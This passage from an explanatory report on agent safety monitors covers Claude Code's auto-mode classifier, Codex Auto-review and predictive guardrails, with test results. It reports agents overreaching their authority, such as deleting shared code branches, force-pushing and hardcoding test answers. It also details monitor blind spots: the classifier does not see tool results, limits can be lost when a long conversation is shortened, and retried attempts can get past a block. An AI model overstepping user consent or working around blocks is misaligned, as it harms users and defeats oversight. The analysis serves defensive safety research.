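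The best-documented check is auto mode in Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic. Claude Code originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these requests and over time stopped looking at them closely. Some switched the requests off, which let the agent do almost anything. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions) of shared code, and another that tried to restructure a live database.

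Claude Code's auto mode replaces the user's approval with a language-model classifier that allows or blocks each proposed action. It became the default on several plans in August 2026. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode.

### How auto mode decides

Most actions never reach the classifier. An allowlist lets through tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files and searching code, along with narrow exceptions the user has set up. Claude Code also allows most edits to files in the project folder, because developers can review and undo them with version control.

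Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It first gives a quick yes or no without reasoning, and is told to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs at once. Otherwise, the classifier looks at the same information again, reasons step by step and gives a final verdict. Anthropic uses this slower check only for flagged actions because it costs more.

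The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's reasoning or the results of the calls. It checks each action against more than 20 rules, which cover harms such as destroying data, sending it to outsiders and weakening security. It also checks whether the user authorised the action. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" does not authorise the agent to delete branches on a shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

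If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal instead of a result, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. Anthropic designed the refusal to include a reason, but in most sessions it now contains only the words "Blocked by classifier", according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an unattended run there is nobody to ask, so the action stays blocked and the agent continues.

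Auto mode judges the likely effect of the next action. It treats a chain of joined commands as one action, and if the agent writes a script and then runs it, its classifier evaluates what the script would do. It does not simulate the agent's whole plan or forecast what the agent or other programs will do later.

Auto mode would probably stop an agent from deleting the folder of order records to free disk space, because one rule forbids irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. The classifier can apply this rule without predicting that the deletion would make the invoices fail. But if the user had asked the agent to delete every folder unchanged for weeks, the classifier would probably treat that as permission, and the invoices would fail.

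### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files the agent can change and normally blocks network access. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Auto-review*, the check applies only when the agent requests an action that the sandbox does not allow. A separate Codex agent then reviews the request, using the conversation and the relevant tool calls and their results. It can also look up missing facts, though it rarely does. If it refuses the request, it gives the main agent a reason. Codex interrupts the main agent after 3 refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews.

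Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an example from use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, all 720 actions would have interrupted the user.

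In a test, the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, in which an agent goes beyond what the user authorised. Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review does not guarantee security. It also does not check actions inside the sandbox, where an agent can still damage files it has permission to edit.

### What the slower check gains and loses

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

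| | Harmless calls blocked | Overreach missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check can only overturn the filter's blocks, so it can reduce unwanted blocks but can't catch a dangerous action that the filter allowed. On 10,000 harmless calls, it would reduce the number of blocks from 850 to 40, but it also let through some dangerous actions that the filter had stopped.

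The 17% is the least certain of these figures because it represents only about nine misses in 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

### Why most misses are about consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes). The agent then tries to force-push, which overwrites the history of the code on the server, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated this as approval for the new one. Anthropic tried rewriting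 the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Flying towards a mountain is dangerous whether or not the captain means to, so a terrain warning system can work without information about the captain's intentions. With an AI agent, the same deletion can be exactly what one user wants and a disaster for another. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) therefore scores how far the agent exceeded its authority separately from how serious the consequences of its unauthorised actions were. Better forecasts would help a monitor judge the consequences, but not whether the user had agreed to the action.

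In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code never overreached on a set of test tasks that stated what the user had authorised, but it overreached on 17.1% of them when the researchers removed that statement. Tests that spell out the limits can therefore make an agent look safer than it would be with ordinary users, who rarely list everything that is off-limits.

Users of auto mode can also set limits during a session, such as "don't push". The classifier then blocks those actions even if its usual rules would allow them. But it finds these limits by rereading the conversation at each check, so a limit can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and removes the message that set it. Anthropic recommends a permanent rule for anything that must never happen.

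*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 tasks, many of them deliberately vague, such as cancelling a user's old computing jobs when similar jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions. Some of these were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. Anthropic exempts such edits because developers can undo them, but that is less reassuring if the file controls jobs that are already running. Of the actions it checked, the classifier missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones.

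Ji and colleagues emphasise that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. They also tested only one model, with simulated tools, in April 2026. But the difference between the two results shows that a monitor's recall depends on how many of the dangerous cases are hard.

### Would a person do better?

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone does not prove that they were careless, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

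Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting a task. They may have rejected many of these because they preferred another approach, not because they saw a danger. Still, the figure suggests that people pay more attention to one decision about a whole task than to dozens of small ones. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve actions automatically more often, but also interrupt the agent more often.

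To measure how well people review individual commands, Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have helped very little. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through (5%), compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

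The testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's performance did not change. Like the floatplane pilots in Alaska, the testers kept getting interruptions that were nearly always unnecessary. However, testers who got through more than 50 requests may have been less careful from the start, which could explain some of the decline.

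The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a dangerous command could not have destroyed any of their own work. Developers might be more careful with their own projects. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study did not test the classifier's main weakness, which is cases where consent is unclear. A reviewer who blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier blocked in the study. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product.

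These limits make the exact figures unreliable, but they probably don't reverse the result. To match auto mode, developers working on their own projects would have to stop more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's results, Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent evidence that auto mode resists attacks.

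Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode by trying to hijack the agent with instructions hidden in outside content. None of the 720 attempts against three Claude models in auto mode succeeded. But with all permission checks off, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. The models themselves were resisting nearly all the attacks, so the test is weak evidence of how much protection auto mode adds. In a separate exercise with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier missed 12% of a set of synthetic attacks,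 and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

### How many blocks are right?

As with terrain warnings, the precision of auto mode depends on the base rate of dangerous actions. Auto mode caught 83% of Anthropic's real cases of overreach and wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At those rates, if 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, it would block about 8 of them and 40 harmless ones, so about 17% of the actions it blocked would be dangerous. The table shows the same calculation for other base rates and for the fast filter alone.

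| Dangerous actions | Blocks that are right, filter alone | Blocks that are right, with the slower check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

With 10 dangerous actions in 10,000, the slower check lets through about one more of them and prevents about 800 unwanted blocks.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how often agents attempt dangerous actions in ordinary work, so the classifier's real precision is unknown. The number of blocks doesn't measure precision, because it includes false positives. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier "is doing real work". But with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one unwanted block, even if the agent never attempts anything dangerous.

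Precision is also hard to measure when users approve requests out of habit. OpenAI tested Auto-review on requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. Some of the 0.9% it refused may have been dangerous requests that users had approved without reading, so not all of those refusals were necessarily mistakes.

### Why an unwanted block costs so little

Low precision does less harm here than in a cockpit. When auto mode blocks a harmless action, the agent usually finds another way with one retry, which is much less disruptive than an unnecessary climb. The agent also can't ignore a block, as a pilot might ignore a warning after too many false alarms, because the blocked action does not run.

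Blocks on harmless actions will also rarely bring in the user if they occur independently. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, 20 such blocks would take about 5,000 checked actions. In practice they probably cluster, because an agent that retries a harmless action in a similar way may be blocked again.

Allowing retries is risky when the block was right. If each attempt at a dangerous action independently has a 17% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 43%. The attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, since the classifier is given the same conversation each time. Still, because of this risk, both companies instruct the agent not to work around a block, and limit the number of refusals.

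The people using an agent can still lose patience with its monitor. OpenAI accepted slightly lower recall in its automated code reviewer to make it more precise, because users bypass a system that is slow or gives too many false alarms. According to Anthropic's August article, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off. A classifier prevents nothing in those sessions, like a TAWS that a pilot has silenced.

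### Harm that the command does not reveal

The classifier can also miss a danger because it has too little context about the user's systems, which Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, gives as one reason risky actions may get through.

Developers often use the command "make clean" to delete temporary files, but what it deletes depends on instructions stored in the project. Those instructions might delete the source code, and a monitor that reads only the command can't detect that.

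*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that also deleted or overwrote an important file. In auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% without any approval system. The comparison is rough because the agent without approvals ran in different software. Wu and colleagues also used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the result doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic supplies it.

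Making the monitor stricter does not solve the problem. Wu and colleagues also tested a stricter model that was given the whole conversation but not what the command would do. Harm fell to 17.6%, but the model blocked 61.8% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless.

Anthropic has since given its classifier more information in some cases. Before running a command that could discard unsaved changes to the code, Claude Code now checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier. This helps prevent one common kind of loss, but it would not protect the folder of order records.

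## How can a monitor predict the consequences of an AI agent's plan?

Claude Code's auto mode can block the deletion of the order records without forecasting that the invoices would fail. To make that forecast, a monitor needs a model of what an action changes and what that change affects. A TAWS can calculate an aircraft's path over the next minute from its position, speed and direction, but no similar formula exists for predicting what will happen on a company's computers.

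A monitor can ask a language model to describe the plan's likely outcome, or use a small neural network that represents the situation as a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. It can also count what happened in past runs and calculate the chance of ending in a dangerous state, or run the action in a sandbox copy of the environment and look at the result.

The table compares the four methods. Its times for past runs come from measurements in *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), and those for language models and compressed states come from the tests in *DreamGuard*.

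| Method | What it predicts | How far ahead | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | A description of the next screen and of later effects | One action, plus a general judgement about the rest of the task | 7 to 19 seconds |
| Compressed states | Numbers that represent the next state, and a risk score | Trained to recognise harm up to three actions away | 0.025 seconds |
| Past runs | The chance of ever reaching a dangerous state | To the end of the run | 0.005 to 0.1 seconds |
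| Sandbox copy | The action's real effect on the copy | As far as the monitor runs the copy | As long as the action takes, plus the copying |

### SafePred's forecast in words

SafePred, a guardrail from Chen and colleagues, checks agents that operate a computer through its screen. Before the task, a language model turns written safety documents into a list of separate rules and merges duplicates. The guardrail adds one general rule, that every action must serve the task. An agent that repeatedly clicks the same button breaks this rule, even though no single click is harmful.

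When the agent proposes an action, the world model receives a text description of the screen, the action, the task, the rules, the agent's plan and up to seven earlier steps. It then writes a short-term forecast of what will change on the screen and a long-term forecast of whether the action will move the task forward, create an obstacle or do something irreversible.

The world model makes its long-term forecast in a single prediction instead of simulating the next ten screens one by one. Chen and colleagues chose this approach because simulated screens become less accurate with each step, and because an attacker's message could appear at any point and change what follows.

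The same model lists the rules that the predicted outcome would break. The action runs if the resulting risk score is 0.7 or lower. Otherwise, the guardrail gives the agent an explanation and advice, and the agent revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a fixed number of attempts.

An agent might change the whole machine's version of Python to get one project running. The short-term forecast is good because the project runs, but the long-term forecast has to include the damage to other programs that need the old version. The guardrail could then advise the agent to create a virtual environment, a separate Python installation for that project alone.

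A language model can make this forecast because many people have broken their computers in this way and written about it. SafePred is much more likely to foresee the Python problem than the missing invoices, because nobody has written publicly about which program reads the order records at one particular company.

In one published case, the agent had to write and test a script that makes a folder read-only. The test needed an administrator's password, and the world model predicted that the agent would type the word "password" at the prompt. After receiving advice, the agent stopped at the prompt and waited for the user.

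All five blocked actions in the published examples have a risk score of 0.8, and all the approved actions score 0. One blocked agent was about to email a stranger because a planted message had told it to, and another kept reopening the same bookmark window. Any threshold between 0 and 0.8 would have given the same results in these examples, so the score works as a yes or no. A designer could not use it to trade missed hazards against unwanted blocks, as the designer of a terrain warning can.

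### How SafePred did in tests

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with an agent based on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and used Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the world model. They used two benchmarks, OS-Harm and WASP. OS-Harm covers ordinary desktop programs and includes both planted instructions and the agent's own mistakes. WASP plants malicious instructions on web pages. The percentages imply 100 tasks on OS-Harm and 84 on WASP.

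| | OS-Harm, followed the rules | OS-Harm, completed the task | WASP, followed the rules | WASP, completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| Agent given the rules, no guardrail | 92% | 17% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard, a reactive guardrail | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

On WASP, compliance rose by 43 percentage points, but giving the agent the rules alone raised it by 35. The rules came from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so they described the kinds of danger in the tests. A company writing its own rules would not have that advantage.

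SafePred's clearer benefit on WASP is that the agent completed far more tasks with it than with HarmonyGuard. Better detection probably explains little of this difference, because SafePred labelled 90.6% of individual WASP actions correctly as safe or unsafe and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. SafePred's advice and the revised plan are a likelier cause, because they return the agent to its task after a block.

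A monitor would also have fewer failures to prevent in a newer agent. In Anthropic's tests, its latest models resisted nearly all planted instructions even without a monitor.

### The 44 long-term tasks

The case for predictive guardrails depends on delayed harm, so the most relevant results are for the OS-Harm tasks that Chen and colleagues classed as long-term. These 44 tasks consist of 22 tasks and a variant of each. The table gives the results as numbers of tasks, converted from the published percentages.

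| | Followed the rules | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 41 of 44 | 10 of 44 |
| General safety instructions | 44 | 1 |
| Agent given the rules, no guardrail | 41 | 8 |
| HarmonyGuard | 41 | 3 |
| SafePred | 44 | 11 |
| SafePred without the long-term forecast | 41 | 10 |

The paper reports a 35% success rate for SafePred on these 44 tasks, but that is its rate for all 100 tasks, and 35% of 44 is not a whole number. SafePred completed 35 tasks overall, including 24 of the 56 short-term ones, so it completed 11 of these 44, or 25%. The agent completed 22.7% of them without a guardrail.

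With SafePred, the agent therefore complied on three more tasks and completed one more. If the guardrail made no difference and each of those three tasks was equally likely to go either way, all three would favour SafePred one time in eight. Without the long-term forecast, both numbers return to those of the unguarded agent. That fits the claim that the forecast produces the gains, but the evidence is the same few tasks.

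General safety instructions also produced perfect compliance, but the agent then completed only one task. SafePred was much better than these instructions, and better than HarmonyGuard, at keeping the agent both safe and useful. It is still uncertain whether SafePred is better than having no guardrail.

Many of the 44 tasks also require little foresight from a monitor. Chen and colleagues selected tasks in which an action could hide a later problem, introduce a security weakness that is not immediately visible, make human review harder, or satisfy a measurement instead of the real goal. For example, an agent might write the expected test answers into a program instead of fixing it. A monitor can detect this by reading the code, without forecasting anything. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks contain few delayed or cumulative harms.

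SafePred's forecasts nearly doubled the number of tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) used per task and roughly tripled the running time. HarmonyGuard was just as slow. Chen and colleagues also trained a much smaller world model on about 1,500 forecasts by larger ones. With this model, compliance on OS-Harm was 94%. Completion was 23%, barely higher than without a guardrail. The model's training examples also came from OS-Harm, so it might do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

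### Three variations on the language-model forecast

SafePred's main world model is a general language model with no special training in forecasting risk. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) train a guard model called Vanguard to forecast risk. Vanguard summarises how the run will probably continue, then uses the summary to judge whether the agent is heading for harm. Training rewards a summary partly for matching what really came next and partly for leading to the right verdict.

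Their example resembles the Python upgrade. An agent sets up a graphics program that depends on an older driver, and later plans to install a newer driver for a different job. The guard has to connect these two steps, which it can do because the earlier setup is part of the same run. The disk-cleaning agent's run, by contrast, contains no mention of invoices.

On LPS-Bench, which tests whether computer-using agents plan safely, attacks succeeded 84.2% of the time without a guard, 7.5% with Vanguard, and 32.3% with the next-best guard. The rate was 21.1% for a version of Vanguard without forecasting and 5.3% for one that was told what would actually happen, so in this test forecasting helped a great deal and a perfect forecast would have added little. But Vanguard learned from 75,180 examples of simulated runs, in which a language model made up the result of each tool call, and real systems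 can behave in ways that no language model would make up.

*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses the forecast to limit the agent's next action before the agent chooses it. The monitor runs on the server that provides the agent's tools. It predicts the state that a proposed tool call will lead to and blocks the call if that state is unsafe. If the state is safe but one more step could do irreversible harm, the monitor allows the call and removes the tools for that step. For example, an agent that gains administrator access might switch off the firewall to keep its connection open. If the monitor has removed the tool for doing that, the agent opens only the port it needs.

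With a GPT-4o agent on ToolEmu, a benchmark of simulated tools, the safety score rose from 0.42 to 0.99 while the utility score fell from 0.25 to 0.22. In a separate cost comparison on the same benchmark, the total cost fell from $2.42 to $1.50 because the agent made 382 calls instead of 584. Each layer can also catch errors that the other misses. In one case, the forecast did not account for an ambiguous result from a search for a guest, so the email tool stayed available. The monitor then blocked the email, which would have sent sensitive access records to the wrong person.

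*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that operate a phone. The monitor first rejects openly harmful requests, then predicts the next screen before each tap. It describes the screen in words instead of drawing it, because safety depends on what the screen does rather than its appearance. On one agent, a combined score for refusing risky operations and completing harmless tasks rose from 0.191 to 0.596.

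The training data for SeerGuard also show that a correct forecast can lead to a doubtful verdict. In one example, the user asks the agent to buy a white T-shirt and the agent taps the checkout button. The forecast that the payment page will open is correct, but the label is "unsafe" because the payment is supposedly unauthorised, although the user asked for the purchase. As with auto mode, the difficulty is determining what the user has agreed to, which a monitor can't do by predicting the next screen.

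### Probabilities from past runs

ProbGuard, first released as Pro2Guard, calculates the probability of harm from records of earlier runs, whereas SafePred's score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of harm. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no conditions that matter for safety, and each combination of answers is a state. The monitor counts how often each state led to each of the others. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one.

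Wang, Poskitt and colleagues give the example of a household robot that must not leave a lit stove unattended for more than 10 minutes. Turning the stove off ends the danger. Suppose, using invented figures, that when the robot is in the kitchen with the stove on, it next turns the stove off in 70% of cases and leaves the room in 30%. Once it has left, it comes back in time in 60% of cases, turns the stove off remotely in 10%, and stays away too long in 30%.

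Let a be the chance of eventually breaking the rule from the kitchen, and b the chance once the robot has left. Then

a = 0.3 × b

b = 0.3 + 0.6 × a

Substituting the first equation into the second gives b = 0.3 + 0.18 × b, so b is about 37% and a is about 11%. The chance of staying safe is therefore about 89% in the kitchen and 63% outside it.

The monitor steps in when the chance of staying safe falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, it would warn the robot as soon as the stove is on. At 70%, it would wait until the robot leaves the kitchen, and at 50%, until the robot has broken the rule.

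This chain does not distinguish a robot that left one minute ago from one that left nine minutes ago, because its states record only whether 10 minutes have passed. The designer could add a condition for whether five minutes have passed. But each new condition can double the number of states, and the monitor needs enough past runs to estimate what happens in each state.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard in simulated driving, on a self-driving system that does not use a language model. The monitor warned before every violation in seven scenarios. With the threshold at 30%, it raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned up to 15.84 seconds ahead. In three scenarios, however, the warning came less than a second ahead. In one of those it came only 0.01 seconds ahead, which was useless because a single check takes about 0.1 seconds.

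The monitor gave its longest warning, 38.66 seconds, with the threshold at 70%. At that setting it also flagged every safe drive, so an alarm did not help distinguish safe drives from unsafe ones. At 50%, it flagged 75% of safe drives. Aircraft terrain warnings involve a less extreme version of the same trade-off between early warnings and unwanted alerts.

The tests also included a household agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The monitor could either stop the agent or add a warning to its instructions and let it reconsider.

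| Response to a predicted risk | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 41% | 59% |
| Stop if the chance of staying safe is below 30% | 29% | 49% |
| Stop if it is below 90% | 3% | 10% |
| Warn the agent if it is below 90% | 14% | 48% |

Warning the agent early led to about as many completed tasks as stopping it late, and half as many unsafe runs. Early warnings do less harm when the agent can change its plan, because an unnecessary one makes it reconsider briefly instead of ending the task. The agent can also ignore a warning, which explains why stopping it at the same threshold was safer.

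Each chain came from only 30 past runs. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that a formal guarantee of its accuracy would take at least 185 runs for driving, and sometimes over 1,000. Even this guarantee would not cover a badly chosen set of conditions.

The main obstacle to using this method on general agents is that someone has to choose the relevant conditions in advance. For the chain to predict the missing invoices, someone would have to include the condition "another service reads this folder". A person who had thought of that could write a rule against deleting such folders instead. The method suits repeated jobs where the hazards are known but it is unclear how close the agent is to one of them.

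### Compressed states

*DreamGuard* uses a language model to convert the task, the latest result and the proposed action into lists of 2,560 numbers. A small network combines these with a running summary of everything the agent has done so far. The summary stays the same size however long the run is, so the thousandth check takes no more computation than the first. The method requires no hand-picked conditions or written forecast.

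From this summary, the network predicts the compressed state after the action and calculates two scores from it. The first is the risk that the action itself does harm, and the second is the risk that the run is leading towards harm. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared workspace and then create a public link to it. Each step looks routine, but the second score can rise with every one.

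To train the second score, the developers mark where harm occurs in recorded runs and give the steps before it a target that falls with distance:

target = e^(−(d − 1) / 1.5)

Here d is the number of steps before the harm. The target is 1 for the step just before the harm, 0.51 for two steps before, 0.26 for three, and 0 for any earlier step. The monitor averages the second score over recent steps, so that one odd reading matters less, and combines the averages with the first score. It blocks an action that is too risky on its own, and holds an action if the combined evidence is high.

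On SafetyDrift, a benchmark of harm that builds up over several steps, DreamGuard caught 96.3% of unsafe runs and flagged 3.7% of safe ones. On average, it intervened 3.63 actions before the harm. Its training targets are 0 for harm more than three steps away, so this is earlier than it was trained to warn. The network may partly be recognising the kind of task that ends badly, rather than predicting a particular harm. The percentages are also consistent with a test set of just 27 safe and 27 unsafe runs, with one false alarm and one miss.

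DreamGuard's developers trained it on other SafetyDrift runs, then tested it unchanged on three other benchmarks. It caught 74% to 77% of unsafe runs and flagged 10% to 29% of safe ones. If one run in 1,000 were unsafe, fewer than one in 100 of its alerts would be correct, even at the 10% false-positive rate. A company would have to recalibrate DreamGuard on its own agents' runs, and would need records of unsafe runs to check how many it catches.

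Predicting the next state reduced false alarms on one of the three benchmarks. The full system flagged 10% of safe runs there, while a version that scored the present state flagged 25% and caught about as many unsafe runs.

The developers also tested DreamGuard with a working agent based on GPT-5.1, using simulated tools and 100 cases. Without a guardrail, 9 of the 48 dangerous cases ended safely, and the agent completed 49 of the 52 harmless tasks. With DreamGuard, 35 dangerous cases ended safely, and the agent completed 47 harmless tasks. With TS-Guard, a reactive guardrail, the agent also completed 47 harmless tasks, and 32 dangerous cases ended safely, three fewer than with DreamGuard. With SafePred, 20 ended safely, though DreamGuard's developers ran this test and SafePred is a competing system.

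DreamGuard's clearest advantage is speed. Over a task of 1,000 tool calls, it would add 25 seconds, while SafePred would add between two and five hours. But neither the agent nor a person reviewing the alert can tell from a score what is wrong with the plan, and a score doesn't give the agent an alternative, such as using a virtual environment.

### Rehearsing the action in a copy

In a rehearsal, the monitor observes what a command does instead of guessing. It copies the relevant files and programs, runs the proposed command in the copy and compares the copy before and after. Rehearsing "make clean", whose effect depends on instructions stored in the project, would show whether it deletes the source code. To test the Python upgrade, the monitor could change the version in the copy and then start the package manager to see whether it still works.

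None of the six systems above tries out the agent's real action in a copy of the user's system, though SafeMCP and JANUS use simulated tools for training and testing. There are therefore no results to compare with theirs, but the main drawbacks are easy to foresee. Copying a large database takes time and storage, and the copy contains the same private data as the original. A command that runs for ten minutes also takes ten minutes to rehearse. It would make sense to rehearse only the few actions that a faster monitor flags, much as auto mode runs its slower check only on actions that fail the fast one.

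Even with an exact copy of the server, the monitor must decide how far ahead to look. Deleting the folder of order records in the copy would at first only free disk space. To see the invoices fail, the monitor would have to move the copy's clock to the last night of the month and let the scheduled programs run. This takes more work than asking a language model to predict the consequences. But the monitor could run every scheduled program without knowing which one mattered, so it could find a dependency that nobody had thought of.

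Rehearsal works only for systems that the monitor can copy. It can't copy an email recipient, a bank or a hosting company, so a developer has to write a stand-in that imitates their replies. At PocketOS, a stand-in for the hosting provider would have revealed the loss of the backups only if the developer who wrote it already knew that deleting the volume also deleted its backups.

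## Do predicted consequences make AI agents safer?

Forecasts have made AI agents safer in some tests where a monitor could use them to block actions. They helped little or not at all where agents were free to ignore them. The most detailed evidence comes from the November 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues, which separately examines how forecasts enter the agent's decision, whether they are right, and whether the agent uses them. Most earlier tests measured only whether an agent with a predictive guardrail ended up safer.

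### Optional forecasts and binding checks

Zhao and colleagues tested agents based on four language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, Google's Gemini-3.7-Flash, and two Chinese models, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B. The agents did digital office work, such as filing a compliance report, in a simulated environment called HarnessAudit, which has rules about which tools, files and information they may use. They also did household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan, in a second simulated environment called IS-Bench.

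Each agent worked under three conditions. In the first, it had no forecasts. In the second, it could query a world model to predict the result of a proposed action, and was then free to take any action. In the third, the world model checked proposed actions before they ran, much like the guardrail of Chen and colleagues. If it blocked an action, the agent had to propose another, which was also checked.

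The table gives the results for digital work. The safety score starts at 100 and falls as the agent breaks rules about tools, files and information. The completion score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks.

| Agent | Safety, no forecast | Safety, optional forecast | Safety, binding check | Completion, no forecast | Completion, binding check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
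| Gemini | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The binding check raised all four safety scores, by 3 to 10 points. The optional forecast raised two and lowered two. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, because Qwen's score without forecasts varied between 76.8 and 78.8 across three sets of runs. But Qwen's score fell by 3 to 6 points whether the optional forecasts came from Qwen or from either of two other models, so the forecasts probably did make that agent less safe.

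An agent that does less work has fewer chances to break a rule, which could explain part of GLM's gain. Dividing the safety points an agent lost by its completion score roughly corrects for this. GLM lost 42 safety points per 100 points of completion without forecasts and 33 with the binding check. The figure also fell for Qwen (from 28 to 18), GPT (31 to 25) and Gemini (35 to 32), so the agents did not become safer merely by doing less.

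The household results are much less clear. Without forecasts, the agents finished 78% to 99% of the tasks, but the benchmark confirmed only 20% to 28% of runs as both successful and safe. With the binding check, this share rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini but fell from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM, from 27.5% to 26.0% for GPT and from 23.0% to 22.4% for Qwen.

The declines could be due to chance. GPT's share of confirmed safe successes on household tasks dropped by 5.5 points when it had the option of consulting a forecast, but it never consulted one, so no forecast can have caused that drop.

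Gemini's gain is uncertain too. The percentages imply that the benchmark scored 157 of Gemini's runs without forecasts but only 94 with the binding check. If the 63 missing runs had all been unsafe or unsuccessful, the share of safe, successful runs with the check would have been about 20%, the same as without it.

Binding checks also increased token use. The average digital task used about 850,000 tokens instead of 135,000, or 6.3 times as many. The average household task used 141,000 instead of 45,000, or 3.2 times as many. Each check has to reread the history and the rules, and each block leads to a new proposal and another check. *DreamGuard* avoids written forecasts because of this kind of overhead.

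### Accuracy can hide missed dangers

To test the forecasts themselves, Zhao and colleagues gave seven prediction models the beginnings of recorded runs. The models had to predict whether the next action, or a particular later one, would be risky. The predictions extended up to six actions ahead for digital tasks and three for household tasks.

Some models were accurate overall but missed many of the risky actions, as any monitor can when most of what it checks is harmless. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 actions are dangerous:

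| Predictor | Dangerous actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 50 | 10 of 950 | 95% | 20% |
| B | 45 of 50 | 100 of 950 | 89.5% | 90% |

Predictor A is more accurate than B, but it misses 40 dangers while B misses five. A developer who chose by accuracy would pick A, which is the worse safety monitor unless unwanted blocks are extremely harmful.

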